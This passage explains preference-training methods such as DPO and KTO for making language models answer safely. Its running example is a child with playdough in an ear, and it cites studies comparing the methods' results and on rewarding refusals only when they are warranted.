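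The acceptable response can come from an expert, a stronger model or the policy itself. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may give only unsafe responses to a difficult prompt, which leaves no contrast to learn from. The researchers therefore add safety instructions to the prompt during training and remove them afterwards. If such instructions raised the chance of the doctor answer from 1% to 20%, that answer would appear in 83% of groups of eight responses instead of 8%. They report that their full method made one small model safer while largely preserving its mathematical ability.

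A refusal is easier to produce than a good answer, but it should be preferred only when refusing is appropriate. Latif and colleagues' reward therefore gives full marks for refusing a harmful request and none for refusing a harmless one. The playdough question is harmless, so a bare refusal would score zero, and the policy would have to suggest a doctor to score higher.

Responses from outside the policy can cause another problem if they always win. When He and colleagues took every chosen response from other models and every rejected one from the model they were training, the trained model averaged 15.9 over three benchmarks, compared with 29.4 when both sources supplied chosen and rejected responses. They suspect that the model learned to recognise the source of a response instead of its quality. A developer who always adds an expert's answer and makes it the winner would create the same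 pattern, so the data should also include pairs in which the policy's own good responses win.

Having annotators rewrite the winner might reduce this problem, because the new response would keep most of the policy's wording. If an annotator replaced only the sentence about tweezers with advice to see a doctor, the two responses would differ only in the dangerous step. Geng and colleagues mention light human edits as a direction for future work, so the benefit is still a guess. Pang and colleagues warn that when two responses are very similar, DPO can make both less likely. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected response would counteract this, and it would be safe here because that response is acceptable. The main drawback is that the annotator must know the right answer, whereas recognising the less bad of two responses may require less expertise.

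Penalties, including the adjustable one in Safe RLHF, also need an acceptable response to shift probability towards.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids comparisons altogether. Each response has a label, good or bad. With r for a response's implicit reward, as in DPO, and z for an estimate of the policy's average implicit reward, the losses are

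loss for a good response = 1 / (1 + e^(r − z))

loss for a bad response = 1 / (1 + e^(z − r))

Training makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. If annotators label both playdough answers bad, KTO makes both less likely, which DPO can do only as a side effect. But KTO doesn't take into account which answer is worse, and penalising a response doesn't specify what should replace it. Training still needs good responses, although these can come from other prompts if the model generalises well enough.

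Pang and colleagues include KTO among the methods they compare with their own. On LLaMA-3-8B, KTO's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 4.3%, compared with 9.4% for DPO. On Mistral-7B the two were nearly equal, and KTO did slightly better than DPO with both models on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. These results provide little evidence about acceptability labels, because the training data consisted of comparisons. The good and bad labels presumably recorded which response had won, so the better of two unacceptable responses would have counted as good. A fairer test would label each response against a fixed standard and measure how often the trained policy's responses fall below it.

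For the playdough prompt, a limited budget is probably best spent on getting one good answer. The developer can then keep the comparison between tweezers and shaking, add the good answer as the winner over both, and use only the good answer for supervised fine-tuning. If no good answer is available, the comparison may still help a weak policy, but the developer should test the policy on that prompt before letting parents use it.
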